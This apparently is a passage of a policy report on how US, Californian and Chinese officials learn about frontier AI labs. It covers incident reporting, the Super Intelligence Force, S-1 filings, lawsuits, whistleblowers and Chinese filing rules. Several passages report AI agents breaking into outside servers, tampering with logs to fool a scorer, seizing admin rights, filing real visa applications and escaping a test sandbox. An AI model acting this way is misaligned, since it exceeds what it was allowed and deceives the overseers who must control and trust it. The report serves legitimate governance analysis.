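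Almost all of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip in late September, about ten weeks after the model sent it. The police heard about it in early October. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents would have shortened the delay by days at most, while better monitoring could have shortened it by two months.

The visa applications went unreported for longer. A model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how it filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government, more than four months after the first ones.

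In both cases, a government body had the evidence before Anthropic understood what had happened. The police had the tip in their spam folder and the State Department had the applications on file, but apparently neither could tell that an AI model had written them. Agencies could perhaps catch some incidents earlier by monitoring their own websites for this kind of traffic.

The October report also described models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

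### Did California's law require any reports?

Cal OES said in August that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was running a hacking test, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

Evidence published after the Cal OES statement somewhat strengthens the case for a report. The category that fits best is deception of the developer, and tampering with logs looks like deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than the people watching them. The company would also have had to conclude that the episode had materially increased catastrophic risk.

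The incident on July 19 fits the definition about as well, even though no outsider was harmed. Agents that act as administrators without permission are arguably deceiving the company about who is in control. It is also easier to argue that catastrophic risk increased, because the agents could reach security systems and one of the models was closely related to Astra, though the developer makes that judgement first.

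The other incidents fit the definition less closely. Limited internet access is not reportable without deception, injury or catastrophic harm, and no public information about the September case suggests any of these. In Anthropic's July disclosures, Mythos 5 misled itself about whether it was in a simulation, which is not the same as deceiving its developer. The Philadelphia tip misled the police, but the model did not hide it from Anthropic, and Haiku 4.5 may be too small to count as a frontier model. The visa applications were unauthorised, but there is no sign that the model concealed them.

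SB 53 probably did not require a report on any of the six incidents, though the two July incidents at OpenAI came closest to requiring one. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the statute, so California can learn very little about how often models escape their developers' controls from a lack of incident reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

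### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

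The visa applications prompted the Force's first action. Around October 9, it told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm quickly. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The Force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action.

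At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, to build a reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which users get around a model's safeguards) and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

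The next day, NIST (the Commerce Department's standards institute), the NSA and CISA published guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. Its central term is a "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and compromises the policies, controls or security measures meant to limit its task or keep it under human oversight. The term applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker manipulating the agent.

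This definition matches what officials would want to know about much more closely than California's does. It clearly covers the events of July 19, and it probably covers the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications. The September incident would count if the model got internet access by bypassing a control. The Philadelphia tip is a harder case, because the model did something foolish that its instructions had not forbidden.

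Under the guidance, companies should also track near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident but stopped short of one. Companies can share information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Officials might learn this way about warning signs like those at OpenAI in May and June, although some of those probably counted as full incidents. Under the guidance, companies should also keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

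### Can the Force make companies report?

The guidance is voluntary, and the legal force of the October instruction is doubtful. A task force would need a statute behind it to create a legal duty, and according to a White House account cited by Stan, the October 15 meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The accord that leading AI executives signed with Trump in September does not settle the matter either, since Trump has called it "morally binding".

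Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis for the Biden-era reporting survey, might give the administration authority if Congress has kept that section in effect. The Force does not appear to have invoked it.

Companies still have good reasons to follow the Force's instruction. After the export-control letter that took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, no developer will want to anger the same administration by withholding a report. But a company that successfully hides an incident has little to fear from an instruction with no clear penalty, and officials most need a legal duty to report in those cases.

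Candid reporting also carries legal risk. Hoefer points out that a useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were inadequate, which is the same information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. OpenAI published its first account on July 21, heard from state attorneys general two weeks later and was facing a lawsuit from California by mid-November.

In November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Force proposed a partial remedy, urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, and the Force does not appear to have published the text of its recommendation, so the details are uncertain, including whether a company would be protected if it reported late or had ignored earlier warnings.

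The idea is sensible, since officials learn more from a company that is not afraid of them. But a recommendation to federal agencies would not by itself stop a state attorney general, a customer or a victim from suing, so a developer's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible. If the protection were too broad, a careless company could avoid federal penalties just by filing a report.

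Victims could also do more of the reporting, as Hugging Face did in July. On November 12 the Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, was then close to expiring. Victims' reports would cover only incidents that affect someone outside the developer, so they would not cover another incident like the one on July 19.

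The Force has 120 days from the adoption of its charter on October 15, or until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It is not clear whether Michael's reporting system must also be ready by February 12.

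According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report as of November 30. Congress could change that with a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Such a regulator would be in a much stronger position to insist on prompt reports, but in early December one of the three proposals was still only a discussion draft.

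## Personal contacts, securities filings, lawsuits and whistleblowers

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His office got that number from OpenAI in an investigation under ordinary business law. Officials also learn about labs by talking to executives, reading what companies tell investors and hearing from employees.

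### Briefings, contracts and people who change jobs

Officials can learn about a new model fastest by talking to lab executives, as Anthropic's early briefings on Mythos Preview showed. But no law governs what executives must disclose in these conversations, and neither side normally publishes notes. The officials involved are mostly senior ones who cannot test what they hear, and no public rule requires them to pass it to CAISI or anyone else with technical staff.

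Governments can also give information to AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended when the White House showed companies its secret testing framework on August 4, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. What the companies told the government in return is not public.

Classified contracts create steadier contact. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Under OpenAI's February 2026 agreement to run models on classified networks, OpenAI engineers with security clearances are to work alongside the department. A cleared engineer could presumably tell a cleared official about an unreleased model, but nothing public suggests that the contracts require it. A customer mainly learns about the version it is buying. The contact can also end abruptly, as it did in the department's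 dispute with Anthropic.

People who move from a lab into government are probably the best at helping officials interpret what labs tell them. UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, from OpenAI. They know which internal records exist and what a lab may be leaving out when it gives a vague answer. But confidentiality agreements limit what they can pass on, and their knowledge quickly goes out of date as labs train new models. People also move from government to labs. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

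### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

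- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

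The accord does not oblige companies to tell the government anything, because the reports go only to the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but only with each other. Several of the practices were already in place at the six companies, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

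The accord could still help officials indirectly. Its first layer covers training, so it applies even to models that a company never releases. If the companies keep their word, each will have an auditor's findings and board papers on such models, and an investigator could subpoena these documents. A company might try to prevent this by having its lawyers commission the audit and then claiming legal privilege.

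### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26, so SEC staff had a version almost five months before the public did. The SEC may have similar information about OpenAI, which also filed confidentially in June but later said it would delay its offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

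Anthropic's filing contains some of the best public evidence on internal use of AI. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, Claude writes about 90% of the company's code. A week later the company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that, according to the amendment, Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures measure the volume of code, so they don't show that research went 45 times faster or how much of the code a person checked.

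An official could also learn from the filing that automated AI research is central to Anthropic's strategy. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. He puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. That figure is less useful for finding a training run, because it covers years of future purchases and does not separate training from serving customers. It may be more useful as a sign of commercial pressure, since Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

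The main reason to trust these statements more than a blog post is section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. If a registration statement contains a materially false statement when it takes effect, or omits a fact needed to avoid misleading investors, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The directors, the executives who signed and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them all a reason to check the numbers. A 1995 law that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings.

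That liability has limits. The SEC reviews whether a company has disclosed enough to investors, but Anthropic warns on the cover of its filing that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Neither the October version nor the November amendment had taken effect when Anthropic filed it. Blog posts also carry some legal risk, since Bonta's suit is partly about what OpenAI told the public.

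The filing can also omit a great deal, because a company has to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor. It could leave out an unreleased model, a failed safety test or a minor escape from a test environment if this would not affect the value of the shares. Risk warnings are often too general to help. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but an official cannot tell from that which model is dangerous or how close the danger is. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger quite a lot to sound like a normal business.

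Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a frontier model's weights would very likely qualify, although California's law does not require a report of the theft alone. It is less clear that an incident like the one on OpenAI's research computers on July 19 would qualify, because the company could conclude that investors would not care.

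The SEC officials who review these filings are mainly lawyers and accountants, and there is no public sign that they brief CAISI or the NSA on what they read in confidential drafts. Once a filing is public, anyone who understands AI can read it, which is an advantage over the confidential summaries in Sacramento.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

State attorneys general can demand records under consumer-protection laws that don't mention AI. Their first big investigation of OpenAI, in June 2026, was mostly about its public products. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* describes a subpoena for records on advertising, health data, the treatment of children and the chatbot's tendency to flatter users. Florida sued separately that month. In the complaint, its Attorney General claimed personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and made every other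 allegation "upon information and belief".

The break-in at Hugging Face led to much more searching questions. Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from August, makes 16 demands of OpenAI, including all documents on the testing that led to the break-in, everything relating to the unreleased model involved, and the notes that agents apparently left for later versions of themselves. OpenAI must also name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model testing, and hand over the related documents. Few known government requests go as deep into a lab's internal work. OpenAI's response is not public, and the lawyers who asked belong to a consumer division that may need outside experts to understand it.

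California's investigation has produced the most public information. Attorney General Bonta announced it in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

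The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives the figure of more than 80 losses of control. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's description of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers use the same definition, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the cases. The state investigation produced a count, whereas OpenAI had not answered Representative Casar's letter asking for one.

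Lawyers for California Attorney General Rob Bonta complain that OpenAI answered their subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state therefore knows the total number of incidents, but probably not what happened in most of them. OpenAI disputes that it was obstructive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's spokesman as saying that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that every major lab faces the same challenge.

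A complaint also presents only one side's case. Bonta's lawyers write that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in OpenAI's published account, the company found the connection itself. The difference bears on whether OpenAI's own monitoring works.

The lawsuit could resolve such points. If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, the state can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, and a judge can punish the company for refusing. This takes months or years, and a judge may seal the most sensitive material. The possible penalty of $2,500 per violation is small for OpenAI, but Bonta also wants court orders that would change how it operates. An order or a settlement could require OpenAI to report regularly to his office, which would give California better information than the summaries provided under the law.

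Congress has mostly written letters. On August 10, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026), 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI how it monitors agents during tests and 22 asked Anthropic about its safety protocols. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Republican and Democratic senators sent OpenAI their own questions in September. A company can ignore a letter or answer only part of it. A committee subpoena is much stronger, but it normally needs the support of the chair or a majority, and no committee has publicly announced one over these incidents. Answers to the letters go to members' offices, where few staff have the training to recognize a technically evasive answer.

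### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials what the company has left out, including things the officials would not know to ask about. SB 53 protects some of these employees by barring a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

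Covered employees include only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who tests models is not covered, and an engineer who notices a problem while working on something else may not be. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and much of what would worry an official is legal.

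A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of employees' reports. No report under SB 53 appears to have become public so far. Any that exist have gone to the attorney general's office, which is also suing OpenAI and can follow up with a subpoena.

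EU law covers more people. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected those who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders who learned of the breach through work. They can report directly to the AI Office, which has technical staff to assess their reports. Because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, an employee in Dublin has a clear remedy, but one fired by a lab in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it.

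The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or violations to regulators or Congress, and stop companies from making them sign those rights away. The SEC's existing whistleblower programme covers only securities violations. It pays people whose information leads to large penalties, so an employee who knows that a statement to investors is false has both protection and a financial reason to report it.

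Most known cases began outside formal channels. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after press reports. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said the company fired him partly over a memo to the board about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal.

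In 2026 insiders seem to have reached officials mainly through the press. Alabama's demand for the agents' notes cites a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. The House Democrats relied on another Reuters story, which said that OpenAI's monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests. On September 29 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. A leak can prompt an official to ask the right question, but the official cannot easily question an anonymous source, and SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a reporter.

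### What intelligence agencies may collect

The NSA could probably learn a lot about a lab by spying on it, but the law largely forbids this. Executive Order 12333, which governs American intelligence agencies, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about a US person's domestic activities, such as training a model in Texas. To wiretap a target in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally needs an order from a special court, which must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

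Agencies may still use public information and anything a company agrees to give them, which is how the NSA got Mythos Preview. The FBI can also investigate crimes, which may include breaking into another company's computers. Investigators could obtain internal messages and logs through search warrants and grand jury subpoenas, but their findings would stay secret unless prosecutors brought charges. The public does not know whether the FBI has opened a criminal investigation into the July break-in.

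Counterintelligence gives the FBI a legitimate reason to talk to labs regularly. Agents can warn a company that foreign spies are targeting it and ask about suspicious employees or stolen files. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files on the company's AI chips and supercomputing systems while working with Chinese firms. The government learns from such a case how a lab stores its secrets and how easily someone can take them, which helps it judge whether the lab's safeguards work. It learns little about what the newest model can do or how staff use it.

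Personal contacts also depend on what the company chooses to share. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI's executives did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. FBI specialists might have reached a different conclusion if they had seen the evidence.

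The same limits do not protect foreign developers abroad, so American agencies are allowed to target a company in Beijing. They may therefore know more about an unreleased Chinese model than about an unreleased model in San Francisco, but whether they do is classified.

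## What China's government can see inside Chinese developers

The Chinese government can learn about an unreleased model in Beijing by asking the developer, which has few legal grounds to refuse. But officials' routine checks mostly cover what a chatbot tells the public and reveal much less about what a lab is building or how its staff use it.

### Filing before launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. Before launch, the company must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It must also register its algorithms under 2022 rules for recommendation systems. The registration states the algorithm's type and purpose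 and includes the company's own security assessment.

The filing for a generative AI service goes first to the CAC's provincial office and then to Beijing. It includes:

- a form on the model's architecture, the computing power behind its training, and the sources and size of its training data
- the company's security assessment
- its instructions to the people who label data
- its list of blocked keywords and its test questions
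- the agreement that users accept

A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, set pass marks for the assessment and later became the basis of a national standard. Under the 2024 version, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Staff must check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and 96% must pass.

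The 31 risks cover banned political and violent content, discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The standard also told developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware or weapons. It set no test for any of these, so a model could pass without anyone having measured how well it hacks.

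Besides reviewing paperwork, CAC officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, the Financial Times reported in July 2024. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a CAC team had audited it in a conference room at its office. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can require such a visit.

By October 31, 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026). Local offices had also registered 955 applications that run on a model already on file. 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 1,112 filed services two months earlier, so the CAC was completing more than two filings a day. At that rate, it probably cannot study many of them in depth.

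The same notice lists only one service whose filing details changed in September and October. Developers update their models far more often than that. Some new versions may count as new filings, but officials may also be relying on descriptions of models that companies have since retrained.

### Before launch, and without one

The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The CAC added this exemption after consulting on a stricter draft. A developer's staff can therefore use a new model for a year without filing anything.

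If the developer plans a launch, Chinese officials may get the model earlier than European officials would get a Model Report. Suppose training ends in March, staff start using the model in April, and the company files in July for an October launch. The CAC would get access to the model three months before the public, but only after three months of internal use.

China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology can apply earlier. They require an institution doing ethically sensitive research to set up a review committee. Outside experts must also do a second review of some projects, including those developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. The institution must register these projects with the government and report on them every year.

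A frontier chatbot could easily fall under the first category while still in development, but an internal agent that writes training code would probably fall under neither. The system also seems unfinished. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that Xin Guobin, a vice minister of industry, said in August 2026 that several cities were being organised to carry out AI ethics reviews.

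### Models that leave the country

China recently created its own compute threshold, but it applies to exports. On October 16, the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). Until the new list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The registration covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price.

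The proposed limits for large models are training compute above 10^26 FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes these figures from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The capability test is useful because it could cover an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did. But applying it requires ranking the models, and outsiders can rank only the ones they have tried.

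The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them overseas. Officials should therefore hear about some releases in advance, but they will not hear about a model that stays inside the company. Foreign customers' use of a Chinese model over the internet does not count as a technology export, according to the ministry's explanation as reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

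The list includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, so Chinese officials clearly worry about models that can hack. But the filing standard for public chatbots has no test for this ability.

### Powers to demand more

Chinese law gives officials several ways to get information beyond these filings. The table shows what each power allows and what the public knows about its use on AI labs.

| Legal basis | What officials can do | Public evidence of use on AI labs |
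|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, Article 19 | Make a provider explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and give technical help | One reported investigation, of DeepSeek and Moonshot |
| Police rules on internet security inspections (2018) | Enter offices and machine rooms, question managers, copy records | No known case about an unreleased model |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Obtain data for national security or criminal investigations | None |
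| National Intelligence Law, Article 7 | Expect companies to support intelligence work | Any use would be secret |
| Cybersecurity incident rules (2025) | Receive reports of serious incidents, usually within four hours | No published report of a model escaping its controls |

Only the first power depends on the company offering a public service. Police or intelligence officers could probably use the other powers to get the logs of a model that only staff use, but they would have to know that the model existed. A Chinese company would have little hope of stopping them in court. China's government has much stronger legal powers here than the US or UK government.

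The investigation concerned data protection. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), Gizmodo reported in September that the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. If the report is right, the regulator is willing to examine leading labs' internal practices.

China's four-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than New York's 72 hours. But China's rules measure seriousness by harm, such as the number of people whose data leaked or the money lost. If agents took over some of a Chinese developer's own computers, as happened at OpenAI on July 19, the incident might not count as serious.

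Officials also talk to companies informally. In July 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai met with the authorities to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The labs may well have described unreleased models, but what they told officials is not public.

### The Party, the shareholders and the power meters

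The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, and company law obliges the company to support the organisation's activities. In a private company, this organisation is supposed to promote Party policy and see that the business obeys the law. A Party secretary who is also a senior manager could easily hear about a new model. There is no public evidence that these organisations report on what models can do, and most of their members have other jobs.

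State shareholders have a more formal route. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. Its director can read board papers and ask questions. The arrangement predates the chatbot boom and seems mainly to concern control over media content. Z.ai has taken money from funds owned by several city governments, which have an ordinary investor's reasons to ask about its next model.

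China's government is better placed than any outside analyst to estimate a lab's computing power. State-owned companies run nearly all of the country's electricity grid, and the big state-owned telecom operators rent out computing power themselves. The government could therefore get meter readings and rental records. No public evidence shows that it uses them to track individual training runs, and Chinese meters would not record any run in a rented data centre abroad.

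Travel limits have attracted more attention than any of these channels. Since early 2026, officials have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA, citing Bloomberg's sources. Some executives' spouses and children now need permission too, even for short trips. Regulations in force since September 15 also allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). It is still unclear how officials will enforce them, according to a Kyodo report carried by RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*.

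To run such a system, officials need a list of the important people at each lab. They may also learn whom those people meet. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials wanted AI executives visiting the United States to declare their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. This information is useful for preventing leaks but reveals very little about the models.

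### What officials say is missing

China still has no dedicated national AI law, 财新网 reported on November 4 in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The day before, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on one. He also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI and rules on data, computing power and algorithms. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周 2026) gives the fullest account.

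Wang said the government would encourage developers to disclose risks promptly and to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. This suggests that officials don't already hear about every serious problem. Standards for the whole life cycle could also cover training and internal testing, which the current filing mostly leaves out.

It is hard to predict how much will change. Wang gave no date or draft text and did not mention internal use. In the same speech, he promised lower compliance costs, transition periods and "sandboxes" where companies can try things out under lighter rules. The industry ministry already counts nearly 200 key AI standards, and many Chinese standards are voluntary.

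Later that month Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published a much more worried essay. 青 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that traditional evaluation methods cannot predict what the most advanced agents will be able to do. 青 called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. On November 27 the journal's website republished the part containing the warnings about frontier models as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

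According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay is about global governance and complains at length about other countries' export controls. Its list of remedies had also appeared in almost the same words in July, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), a commentary that blamed the Hugging Face break-in on American laxity. The essay is good evidence that monitoring and early warning are unfinished, but it does not show what officials know about any particular Chinese lab.

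The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese government guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. It also reports that developers may commission outside safety assessments, but that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

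### How much does Beijing understand?

Specialists disagree about how much the government can see, partly because they look at different things. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan described the algorithm registry as scaffolding that regulators can reuse, and argued that regulators gain expertise with each new set of rules. By that reasoning, the CAC has been gaining expertise for more than three years. Zhai Wei, a legal scholar in Shanghai, said in 2022 that companies had certainly given the regulator much more detail about their algorithms than it published.

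In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Beijing controls content strictly but is otherwise lenient because it wants its AI companies to succeed. She warns that this could leave regulation dangerously far behind the technology. If she is right, Beijing has less reason to ask a successful lab awkward questions.

American officials tend to stress how close the labs are to the state. One told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. If so, some Chinese agencies may know its finished models well because they are customers.

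China has researchers who can test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published evaluations of models' ability to hack, deceive and help with biological weapons. It is unclear how often such researchers get unreleased models from private companies or brief the Cyberspace Administration of China. A national network of AI safety institutions, launched in 2025, has so far mainly represented China abroad.

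Sheehan and Zhang may both be right, since the CAC can know a great deal about public chatbots while knowing little about internal agents. The more recent evidence favours Zhang's view on dangerous capabilities. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the isolated environment in which UK AISI was testing it. Chinese officials may have seen similar behaviour in their own tests, but the 2024 filing standard did not require anyone to look for it.

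## Who can check whether a developer's reports are true

Most of the information described so far comes from the company it is about, apart from satellite images and the tests that governments run themselves. To check the earlier claim that software monitors everything an internal model does, an official would need access to the monitor, its logs and its engineers, and a way to punish the company if the claim was false.

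The table shows which of these powers Western governments have. "General law" means officials would have to use a law written for another purpose, such as consumer protection. The table leaves out search warrants, which police can seek if they suspect a crime. China's police can enter a developer's offices and copy its records.

| Government | Demand records | Question staff | Test the model | Require an audit | Enter premises | Punish a false statement |
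|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | General law | General law | No | No | No | Up to $1 million |
| New York | General law | General law | No | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | General law | General law | No | Yearly from 2028 | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
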